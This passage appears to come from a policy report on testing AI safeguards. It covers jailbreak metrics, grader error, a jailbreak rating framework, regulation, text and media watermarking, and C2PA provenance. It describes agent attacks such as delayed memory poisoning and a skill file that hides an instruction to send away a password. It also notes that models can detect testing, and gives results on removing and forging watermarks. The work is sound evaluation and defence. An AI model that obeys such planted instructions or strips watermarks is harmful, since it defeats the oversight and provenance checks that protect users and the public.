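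Two people read the sources independently and often disagreed about what to count. Together they recorded 367 attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists. When both recorded the same safeguard, they agreed only 41% of the time on which part of the system it protects. A resolver then went back to the sources to settle the differences. Another team might well arrive at different totals, but strong pairings would have to be about ten times as common to make up half of the 660.

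Truong-Le and colleagues name the kinds of attack with the largest gaps in evidence, though they do not rank the eight classes of attack by coverage. One kind is delayed attacks, such as a false note in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. Another is semantic attacks, which use ordinary language instead of malicious code. For example, a file that teaches an agent a new skill may look like documentation but contain an instruction to send away a password. A third is compositional attacks, in which several harmless-looking pieces do damage together.

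Recovery after a successful attack has received the least attention. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 are designed to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them and 48 to contain the damage. Only 14 repair what the attacker changed, and two help with the wider response, such as warning other users. If a planted email has left a false note in an assistant's memory, someone has to find the note, the messages the assistant hid because of it, and any decisions that depended on those messages.

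### Why a good test score can mislead

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, and developers can train their models against the list if it is published. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test items private for this reason. But a fixed list, even a private one, doesn't adapt to the model being tested.

The mix of attacks also affects the score. Suppose a benchmark contains 900 role-play attacks and 100 that encode the request. If a model stops all the role-play attacks and none of the encoded ones, the attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who encodes requests will succeed every time. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, wants its jailbreak benchmark to have balanced coverage of every branch of its attack taxonomy. Testers should also report the result for each kind of attack, since an attacker will choose the one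 that works best.

All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety test. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A small gap can be misleading, because a model that already does badly without an attack has little room to do worse.

In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, attackers got past Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Both figures are for a single try, so they don't measure how well either model would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

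Automated graders cause larger errors as safeguards improve. If a share p of attacks truly succeed, the grader recognises a share d of those successes, and it wrongly marks a share f of the failures as successes, then the measured success rate is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

FAR.AI's graders missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If graders with that miss rate also wrongly marked 1% of failed attacks as successes, a system that attackers beat 1% of the time would have a measured rate of 1.66%, and a system they beat 0.1% of the time would have a measured rate of 1.07%. A tenfold improvement would therefore look like a fall of about a third. Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the answers marked as successes and another of those marked as failures. They can then estimate both error rates and use them to calculate the true success rate from the measured one.

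Evaluators sometimes test a different version of a system from the one customers get, as happened when AISI tried to check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5. Agents are harder to test in the form customers will use, because their tools and permissions can change after the test. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an attack that is harmless in a restricted test environment may do damage when the agent has wider access. Reports of agent tests should therefore list the agent's tools and permissions as well as the model.

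Testing is also uneven across subjects and languages. The industry practices in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. These are sensible priorities, but success in these areas is weak evidence that safeguards work against fraud or fake nude images. *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for national security and public safety, instead criticises general safety benchmarks for often neglecting subjects relevant to national security. The Frontier Model Forum released its brief on "emerging practices" for multilingual testing in weapons and cyber risks only in July 2026, according to its *Publications* list.

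Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on to oversee a model's reasoning and actions are weakening.

Very little of this evidence comes from real attackers. Testers usually stop once they have shown that an attack works, whereas a criminal also has to make money from it and avoid being caught. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Such a case shows that the threat is real, but it doesn't show how many other attackers gave up, lost their accounts or switched to another model.

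### Designing a test that can support a decision

A useful test specifies the attacker. For example, a developer can test the claim that a customer with $10,000, a month and no inside access will rarely get a working exploit from the system, whereas "resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test. The testers should spend the whole budget and change their methods as they learn. They should be able to open new accounts if a real attacker could, and the developer should keep banning accounts as it normally would.

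The same test should measure how often the system refuses honest users. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. It gives each model one score for risky answers and another for refusing the harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would get the best possible score for risk and the worst for refusals. The harmless prompts are a better test of refusals than a general sample of traffic, which contains mostly requests that no safeguard would block.

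Scale AI has a panel of models judge each answer, using separate marking criteria for each prompt. Separate criteria should help a judge distinguish a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. The panel reduces errors only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

Retesting after a repair should cover false refusals as well as variations of the original jailbreak. A classifier can stop a jailbreak by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and that would look like an improvement in a test that measured only attacks.

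Developers also need to connect test results to the harm a system could cause. One way is a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For an AI system, the main claim might be that misuse will cause less than a stated amount of expected harm each year. The developer has to support each step of the argument from the test results to that claim.

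Suppose 1,000 people a year are each willing to spend up to $10,000 on jailbreaking a model, and the developer gives 30 independent teams the same budget each. If 9.5% of such attackers could succeed, all 30 teams would still fail about one time in 20. So even if every team fails, the developer can't rule out 95 successes a year at 95% confidence. To rule out more than 10 a year, the developer would need about 300 teams to try and all fail.

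If one success in 100 led to an attack that cost its victims $50 million, 95 successes a year would cause expected harm of about $48 million. The developer can subtract from this estimate the harm that the same people would have done with another model, and it can argue that professional testers are more skilled than most attackers, but it needs separate evidence for each argument.

The test supplies only the upper limit of 9.5%. The number of attackers and the chance that a success leads to harm have to come from other sources, and they are probably the least certain figures in the calculation. A safety case can't remove that uncertainty, but it makes the developer write the numbers down. Critics can then dispute a specific figure, such as whether there are 1,000 attackers or 10,000, which is more useful than arguing over whether a model is "robust".

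There are too few cases of rare catastrophes to estimate the chance of harm well. A developer could instead set a limit on successful attacks and make worst-case assumptions about the resulting harm, but a very low limit would still be hard to demonstrate with so few test teams.

### Rating a jailbreak that someone has found

After testers find a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that companies and governments needed a common scale for judging that urgency. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the draft covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

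The framework covered in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure its severity, and ease of deployment and discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The article describes the lowest and highest scores on each scale.

| Score | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
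| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

A jailbreak that made a model as useful for hacking as it would be without safeguards, both for finding flaws and for writing malware, would score 3 for capability gain and 3 for scope. It would score 0 for deployment if an expert had to guide it throughout, and 0 for discovery if testers needed privileged access to find it. If someone later automated the jailbreak and posted it online, the deployment and discovery scores would also rise to 3.

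A well-known trick that a novice can use, but that offers nothing new and works on one target, scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. Its total is 6 out of 12, the same as the original version's, although only the original version gives an attacker anything of value. The Forum combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, but it also uses capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. That should keep a useless trick from getting a high rating just because it is easy to use.

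The baseline for capability gain moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrated this in July with its own, very similar draft scale. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker no advantage. The bypass that led to the order against Fable 5 would also score zero for capability gain if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work.

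A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but if five companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak zero. A jailbreak's rating can also fall without any repair, because an open-weight model has become more dangerous. Developers should therefore publish the baseline they used, and nobody should read falling ratings over several years as proof that safeguards have improved. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their usual procedures.

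The scores also depend on judgment. Reasonable people could disagree, for instance, about whether an expert has to "steer" a model, and a developer has an interest in a low rating for its own product. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. The Forum could check its own scale by having several outside teams score the same jailbreaks separately. It advises against relying on the current version, which is sensible until someone has run such a test.

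The framework rates one known jailbreak at a time. It can't estimate how many others exist, so a system with no highly rated jailbreaks may be secure or may have had few skilled testers.

### What company policies and laws require

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks from their models. Every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold. These tests measure what the model can do, so they can show that it needs a safeguard but not whether the safeguard works.

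The thresholds may be too vague to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's external testing but urged the company to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to tell the authorities when a model crosses one. It also asked OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. A test just before public release comes too late to protect against misuse inside the company.

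Of the four sets of laws compared here, the EU's most directly requires developers to test models by attacking them. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning and, in most cases, for independent evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the document a company might write, drawing mainly on the code.

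California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess whether their protections against catastrophic risk work. The law lets them choose their own tests and thresholds. A developer that did little testing could comply by describing its approach accurately, but would then have to defend it publicly. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

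New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

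If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass. They would learn much more about its safeguards by repeating some of the company's tests on the released system with attacks of their own. Regulators will learn from the incident reports about some cases that went badly wrong, but not about the attacks that safeguards stopped, so they won't be able to calculate how often the safeguards work.

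### Access and data for better tests

Companies could start by all reporting the same details: the attacker's budget and access, the number of tries, the threshold for success, the grader's error rates and the share of harmless requests refused. At present they usually compare a new model with their own previous one. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that this can show improvement but not whether the model is secure or how it compares with competitors. For agents, Truong-Le and colleagues propose a common format that separates how an attack works from how it reaches the agent and what triggers it.

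Researchers could estimate the share of safeguards that work in the 382 untested pairings by testing 50 pairings chosen at random. Each would go to a team that had no part in inventing either the attack or the defence. The estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, and random selection would avoid the bias that arises when inventors choose their own tests. After that, researchers should give priority to safeguards that companies already rely on, especially those against delayed attacks.

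Independent testers need access to the system that customers use, permission to attack it and freedom to publish what they find. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. That is a good start, but Gray Swan also does private work for AI companies and developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which has an interest in defending its own AI safety policy. Several testers with different sources of income would be more convincing than one, particularly if they sometimes repeated each other's work.

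Companies hold most of the data on real misuse. They could publish how many accounts they closed for attempted jailbreaks, how many attempts those users made before their accounts were closed, and how many harmful answers they discovered only later. To estimate how many attackers they miss, they could have authorised testers pose as attackers in ordinary traffic without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 40 of 50 testers and 400 real attackers over the same period, there were probably around 500 real attackers, about 100 of them undetected. The estimate will be too low if real attackers hide better than the testers.

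Field studies could measure the effect of a safeguard in normal use. A company that has two versions of a classifier, and good reason to think both are safe, could assign accounts to them at random and compare confirmed misuse and false refusals. It shouldn't switch off a safeguard that it knows prevents serious harm just to create a comparison group. Serious misuse may be too rare for a study to detect a difference, so these studies are better suited to common harms such as fraud.

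Recovery is easier to study because researchers can create the damage themselves. They could plant a false memory in a test agent, let the agent work with other agents for a month, and then tell the defenders only that something is wrong. Researchers could then measure how long the defenders take to find the source, how much damage they repair, and how much legitimate memory they delete.

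## Watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content

A watermark can help people work out where a fake recording or machine-written essay came from once it is in circulation. Without a watermark, they have to look for other signs that AI made it.

### How a secret key marks text

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a probability and draws the next one at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a pattern in these draws. A secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the software slightly raises the chances of the green tokens. The same token can therefore be green in one place and red in another.

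A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. If each list holds half the vocabulary, people who write without the key will use green tokens about half the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score is how far the number of green tokens is above chance, in standard deviations. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is 5.7, which only about one unmarked text in 130 million would reach. If someone rewords the text so that only 112 of the 200 tokens are green, z falls to 1.7, which about one unmarked text in 22 would reach. This is below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues set, so the detector would no longer flag the text.

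The watermark could still be detectable in a longer text after the same rewording. If 56% of tokens are still green, as in this example, the z-score passes 4 at about 1,100 tokens. A claim that rewording removes a watermark is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the length of the text.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, even when it is long. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", so slightly raising the probability of other tokens makes no difference, and raising it a lot would produce nonsense.

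### How SynthID differs

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. Google's SynthID-Text, which has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, can avoid this by using the key only to choose between tokens that the model has already drawn. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates with its usual probabilities. The system then scores each candidate using the key and the preceding tokens, and keeps the one with the higher score. The full system runs a tournament with more candidates and several rounds.

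The scores are effectively random, so they favor neither candidate on average, and any single answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. But the winners' scores are higher than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure this. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99%, both candidates will be "Obama" about 98% of the time, and in those cases the key cannot affect which word is chosen.

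*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On 500 questions, the watermark affected the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. With the threshold set to flag 1% of texts without a watermark, the detector recognised 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code it did little better than chance, partly because 25–31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

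Kirchenbauer and colleagues had detected 98.4% of 200-token passages with a far stricter threshold. But they used an older, smaller model, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector although a trained one exists, so the watermarks may not explain the whole difference. The difference still fits the trade-off between the two designs, since a watermark that is allowed to change the model's probabilities can leave a stronger signal.

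Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark text with a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and its own tests show that editing can weaken the watermark (Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026). OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines green lists with sampling that preserves the model's probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this combination makes the watermark harder to detect.

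### Images, audio and video

Watermarks in images and video are tiny changes to many pixels, and watermarks in audio are tiny changes to the sound wave. Developers often train one network to add the changes and another to recognise them, even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. An image has millions of pixel values that can carry the signal, while a short text has only a few hundred word choices, so it is easier to repeat the signal in an image and to recover it from a damaged copy.

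Google says its SynthID watermarks for these media survive cropping, filters and compression, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*. The company has marked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from the 100 billion that ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reported in May.

Watermarks withstand everyday changes more easily than attacks. The Key Update by Bengio and colleagues cites studies in which relatively simple processing removed, forged or degraded watermarks and other provenance signals.

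### Removal and forgery

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much an attacker gains from access to a text watermark's detector. To test removal, they used watermarked answers to 1,000 questions; the answers averaged 360 tokens. To test forgery, they tried to add a watermark to 1,000 human answers that averaged 220 tokens. The detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of unwatermarked texts.

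The table gives the share of texts on which each attack succeeded. The ranges cover two green-list watermarks and two that, like SynthID, use the key as a source of randomness. Attackers with a yes-or-no detector could check several versions of each text.

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4–95.2% | 81.4–98.9% | 99.5–100% |
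| Removal by editing 10% of the text | 1.5–34.4% | 1.6–40.4% | 15.9–98.7% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6.2–78.6% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of the text | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56.3% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent watermark removal, because rephrasing the text with a small open-weight model usually removed the watermark without access to the detector. Secrecy does more to prevent forgery. Access to a detector that scores every token made forgery practical against some of the watermarks, but access to one that answers only yes or no barely helped. This suggests that companies could offer the public a yes-or-no detector for text at fairly low risk.

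An attacker can forge watermarked text without using a detector, for example by inserting a person's name into a marked sentence to make it defamatory. Nearly all the original tokens remain, so a detector correctly finds the watermark, and the company behind the model appears to be responsible for the defamation. Making a watermark survive more editing also makes this kind of forgery easier. Attackers can also collect a large amount of marked text and work out enough of the watermark's pattern to imitate it.

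### False alarms

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more watermarked text. Suppose a teacher uses the SynthID detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested to check 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each, 100 of them written by a watermarked model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag 39 of the watermarked essays and about nine of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so nearly one in five flagged essays would be a false alarm.

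Checking for several companies' watermarks raises the risk of a false alarm. Each company has its own key and there is no shared detector, so each watermark needs a separate check. If a teacher ran a human-written essay through 20 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one would flag it about 18% of the time.

People may also misread a correct result. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team could put an AI signature on its own press release by using Claude to clean it up. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of a watermark to detect, but a translation by Claude is watermarked throughout because Claude chose every word. A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Nemecek and colleagues found few published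 error rates for such mixed texts, and none from a company's own detector in use.

### Generators that add no watermark

A watermark can't help identify content from a generator that doesn't add one. mvidmar, a Substack author, cites an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems in which only 38% had adequate watermarking. The analysis predates the EU's marking rules, which took effect in August 2026, so the share has probably risen. OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its images, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes, this does nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

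Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company adds the watermark it describes. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He had the model write a number and a short phrase, then choose one of four words. If a key was influencing the choice, changing the number should have shifted it in a consistent way. Ten versions of the test found no such shift in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

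In a redesigned test, the probability of Fable's preferred word varied by 57 percentage points between numbers, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open-weight model later showed a 59-point variation even without a watermark. But when Anthropic started watermarking the other two Claude models, one of them began to vary as much as Fable. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, though it took months of work to reach even this tentative conclusion.

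### The argument that no watermark can be permanent

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) argues that better engineering cannot solve the removal problem. It defines a watermark as "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the content much worse, and proves that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold. First, the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the original request. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, after enough steps, can lead to almost any other good answer.

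The proof relies on the need to avoid false alarms. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content can flag only a small share of all possible good answers. An attacker who keeps changing an answer, and undoes any change that lowers its quality, eventually reaches what is practically a random good answer, which the detector probably won't flag. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key, and the new answer doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. A cheating student, for example, needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

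Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three text watermarks. The average detection z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same approach also removed image watermarks.

One objection is that the assumptions may fail when they matter. For example, someone who asks a model for a legal contract because they can't write one may not notice that a small change has ruined it. Zhang and colleagues respond that the attacker can ask a model to judge the quality, since checking an answer is usually easier than writing one. This response gets stronger as models improve. The second assumption fails when only one good answer exists, but in that case the answer can't be watermarked either.

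Nemecek and colleagues reply that the theorem rules out a permanent watermark without showing that removal is easy. Similarly, the proofs about jailbreaks show that an attack exists but not how much effort it takes. For text, the results from Milis and colleagues largely establish that removal is easy, because a single rephrasing takes little effort. The theorem is more important for images and audio, where watermarks can be tougher and could still become harder to remove.

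### Open-weight models

Green lists and SynthID-Text depend on software that users of an open-weight model can leave out. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) sorts watermarking methods by whether developers apply them before, during or after training, or when the model chooses its next token. For an open-weight model, the useful methods leave a watermark in the weights.

One approach is to train a model to imitate watermarked text until it favours the tokens that make up the watermark without extra software. Desyatirikov cites 2024 work by Gu and colleagues in which models learned a watermark this way. Meta's Stable Signature similarly trains the part of an image model that produces the final picture to add a watermark.

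Developers can also put a pattern in a model's weights that identifies the model. This could show that a company is selling a copy of someone else's model, but it doesn't help a reader who has only a piece of text. The Key Update also describes research on how to tell whether one unmarked model is a fine-tuned version of another.

Fine-tuning can remove a watermark built into a model's weights, just as it can remove the model's refusals. A company might weaken the watermark without noticing by training the model on its own unmarked documents.

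Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who make this material have a strong reason to remove watermarks, so watermarks are least reliable for some of the most harmful content.

### Detectors that work without a watermark

Other detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing. Some are classifiers trained on human and machine text, and others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. They can examine text from any generator without its developer's cooperation. But they don't check for a watermark, so their accuracy depends on how much AI text naturally differs from human text.

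A new model can have different writing habits from its predecessor. Anthropic gives two examples of habits in current models: overuse of the word "quietly" and frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y". If a developer trains these out of its next model, a detector that relied on them will miss more text until its maker retrains it. A detector's good score on last year's models is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on this year's. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, though that is also weak evidence about the commercial detectors of 2026.

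Nemecek and colleagues note that paraphrasing text, or simply asking a model for a different style, can get it past these detectors. Mixed text also has no single correct label. If a person writes a report and a model rewrites two of its ten paragraphs, both "AI-generated" and "human" are misleading.

Some groups of writers are also falsely accused more often than others. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found several detectors biased against non-native writers of English. A likely reason is that people with a smaller English vocabulary write more predictably, and these detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI.

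An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 900 honest native writers and 5.5% of 100 honest non-native writers, its overall false-alarm rate is only 1%, but more than half of the people wrongly flagged are non-native writers.

Watermark detectors don't have this bias, because they check for a key, not style. They may still work better in some languages than in others. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests in 11 languages that found uneven detection.

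### Whether a removable watermark is still useful

Watermarks can be useful even if a determined attacker can remove them. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email are not trying to hide where it came from, and some who are will forget to remove the watermark or not know how.

A watermark is more informative when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose half the texts in a collection come from a model that watermarks its output, 60% of those still have a detectable watermark, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the other texts. Detecting a watermark raises the chance that the model produced the text from 50% to 99.8%, while detecting none lowers it only to 29%. The 99.8% figure assumes that nobody forges watermarks. The 29% figure would be higher among people who intend to deceive, because more of them would remove the watermark.

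Watermarks suit uses where missing some AI content is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues list three such uses: keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation less convenient. Watermarks are a poor way to certify that a person made something. A watermark also cannot prove on its own that a student cheated, since the student may have used the model only to translate or edit.

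Watermarks differ from fingerprints in two ways. A fingerprint identifies a person, whereas Anthropic says its watermark identifies only the model. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly identify customers by giving each one a different key, and that outsiders could not tell. A burglar also has to put on gloves for every burglary, whereas software could remove watermarks automatically. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 people had starred a GitHub tool advertised as doing this, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. If word processors or browsers included working removal tools by default, even careless users would leave no watermark.

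On balance, watermarking is worth doing where its drawbacks are small, as they seem to be for prose and images. But engineers can't claim that watermarks are hard to remove, at least from text.

### Building watermarks that people can check

The best way to test whether watermarks survive ordinary editing would be to ask people to shorten, correct and combine marked texts as they would at work, then measure how often the watermark remains at each text length. Other participants would try to reverse a text's meaning with as few changes as possible while keeping the watermark. Reporting both results together would stop developers from improving one at the expense of the other.

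A text could also carry both a watermark that survives editing and a cryptographic signature that breaks if anyone changes the text. The watermark would show that a model was involved, and an intact signature would show that nobody had changed the passage since. If someone inserted a name, the signature would break, so a reader would know not to blame the model for the exact words.

*DHMark* (2026) describes a dilemma for public watermark detection. If the company keeps the key secret, everyone has to trust its detector, but if it publishes the key, attackers can use it to imitate or avoid the watermark. Anyone can use Google's SynthID detector for images, video and audio. Anthropic still restricts its text detector to approved users, including some companies that need to check their own Claude output, but plans to widen access.

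Milis and colleagues propose using two watermark keys and publishing only one. The software picks one of the two at random for each token, so both keys give similar scores on unforged text. A forger who relies on the public detector raises only the public key's score, and the company can detect the gap. In their tests, the strongest forgery fooled the basic detector on almost all human texts, but comparing the two scores caught most of the forgeries.

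The split weakens the public signal. In the green-list example, a public key that influenced only half of the tokens would lower z from 5.7 to 2.8, and the text would have to be four times as long to bring z back to 5.7. Cryptographic schemes that let anyone check a watermark but only the company create one would avoid sharing a secret, but Milis and colleagues find that none is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. A useful goal would be a public-key watermark that works on a few hundred tokens of lightly edited prose.

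Companies could make it much easier now for outsiders to test their watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues ask them to release matching answers with and without the watermark, provide a detector that reports a score, and disclose when they switch the watermark off. Since detailed scores help forgers, companies should probably give scores only to accredited testers and a yes-or-no result to everyone else.

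For open-weight models, researchers should measure accidental and deliberate watermark removal separately. To test accidental removal, they could fine-tune a watermarked model on common business data, compress it and merge it with other models, checking the watermark after each change. To test deliberate removal, they could give attackers fixed budgets to remove the watermark without making the model noticeably worse. A watermark that survived only the accidental changes would still help trace content from honest users, but it would not justify treating unmarked content as human-made.

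Detectors that work without a watermark need to be tested on text from models released after the detector was finished. The human-written texts in these tests should date from before chatbots were common, so that researchers can be sure a person wrote them. They should also include enough texts by non-native writers for researchers to report the false-alarm rate for that group separately.

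## Signed metadata and the labelling of content online

Signed metadata is a separate record stored in a file, whereas a watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. The record can give much more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. The main standard for these records, which are called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which built on earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that could make them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and image generators now attach them too.

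### How a signed record works

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records statements about the picture, such as that it created the picture and when. It then calculates a hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed even one pixel. It adds the hash to the record and signs it all with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. An outside service can also add a time-stamp, which shows that the picture and its record existed by that moment (C2PA, 2025).

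If the photographer crops the picture, the old hash no longer matches the image. The editing program therefore makes a new record that lists the crop, contains a new hash and keeps the old record as history. It signs the new record with its own key.

A viewer, such as a website for checking pictures, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The public key comes in a certificate, and the viewer checks that the issuer is on C2PA's trust list and has not revoked the certificate.

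If everything matches, nobody has changed the picture or the record since the holder of the private key signed them. The signer is usually the company that made the camera or software. *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes how a photographer who wants to be named can add a separate proof of identity.

A valid signature does not prove that a photograph shows a real event. A camera signs a photograph of a staged flood the same way it signs one of a real flood, and a signer can omit information from the metadata.

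The absence of signed metadata is almost no help in judging whether a picture is AI-made. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-made, 10% of those still have signed metadata, and 1% of the real photographs have it. A picture without signed metadata then has a 48% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% before anyone checked.

### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a fake picture of the same street. The file contains a signed record that names the generator, and the picture also has a watermark. The person takes a screenshot on their phone, which copies the pixels into a new file without the record. When they post the screenshot, the platform has no record to read and probably won't label the picture unless it checks for the watermark.

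If the person had posted the original file, the platform could have read the record and labelled the picture. But platforms usually compress or resize uploads, so the hash no longer matches, and most drop the record altogether. Anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere is then posting a file with no record, even if the first platform labelled it correctly. A platform could avoid this by signing a new record that lists its own changes.

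### How often platforms label AI content

Several groups have posted AI-made content to see whether platforms would label it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, did this in October 2025 and repeated the audit in March 2026. Washington Post reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed the video's signed metadata, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

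In the most detailed test, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood" and "war" and looked for deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was realistic enough to mislead someone who knows little about digital media.

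| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 of their own posts on five platforms | 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
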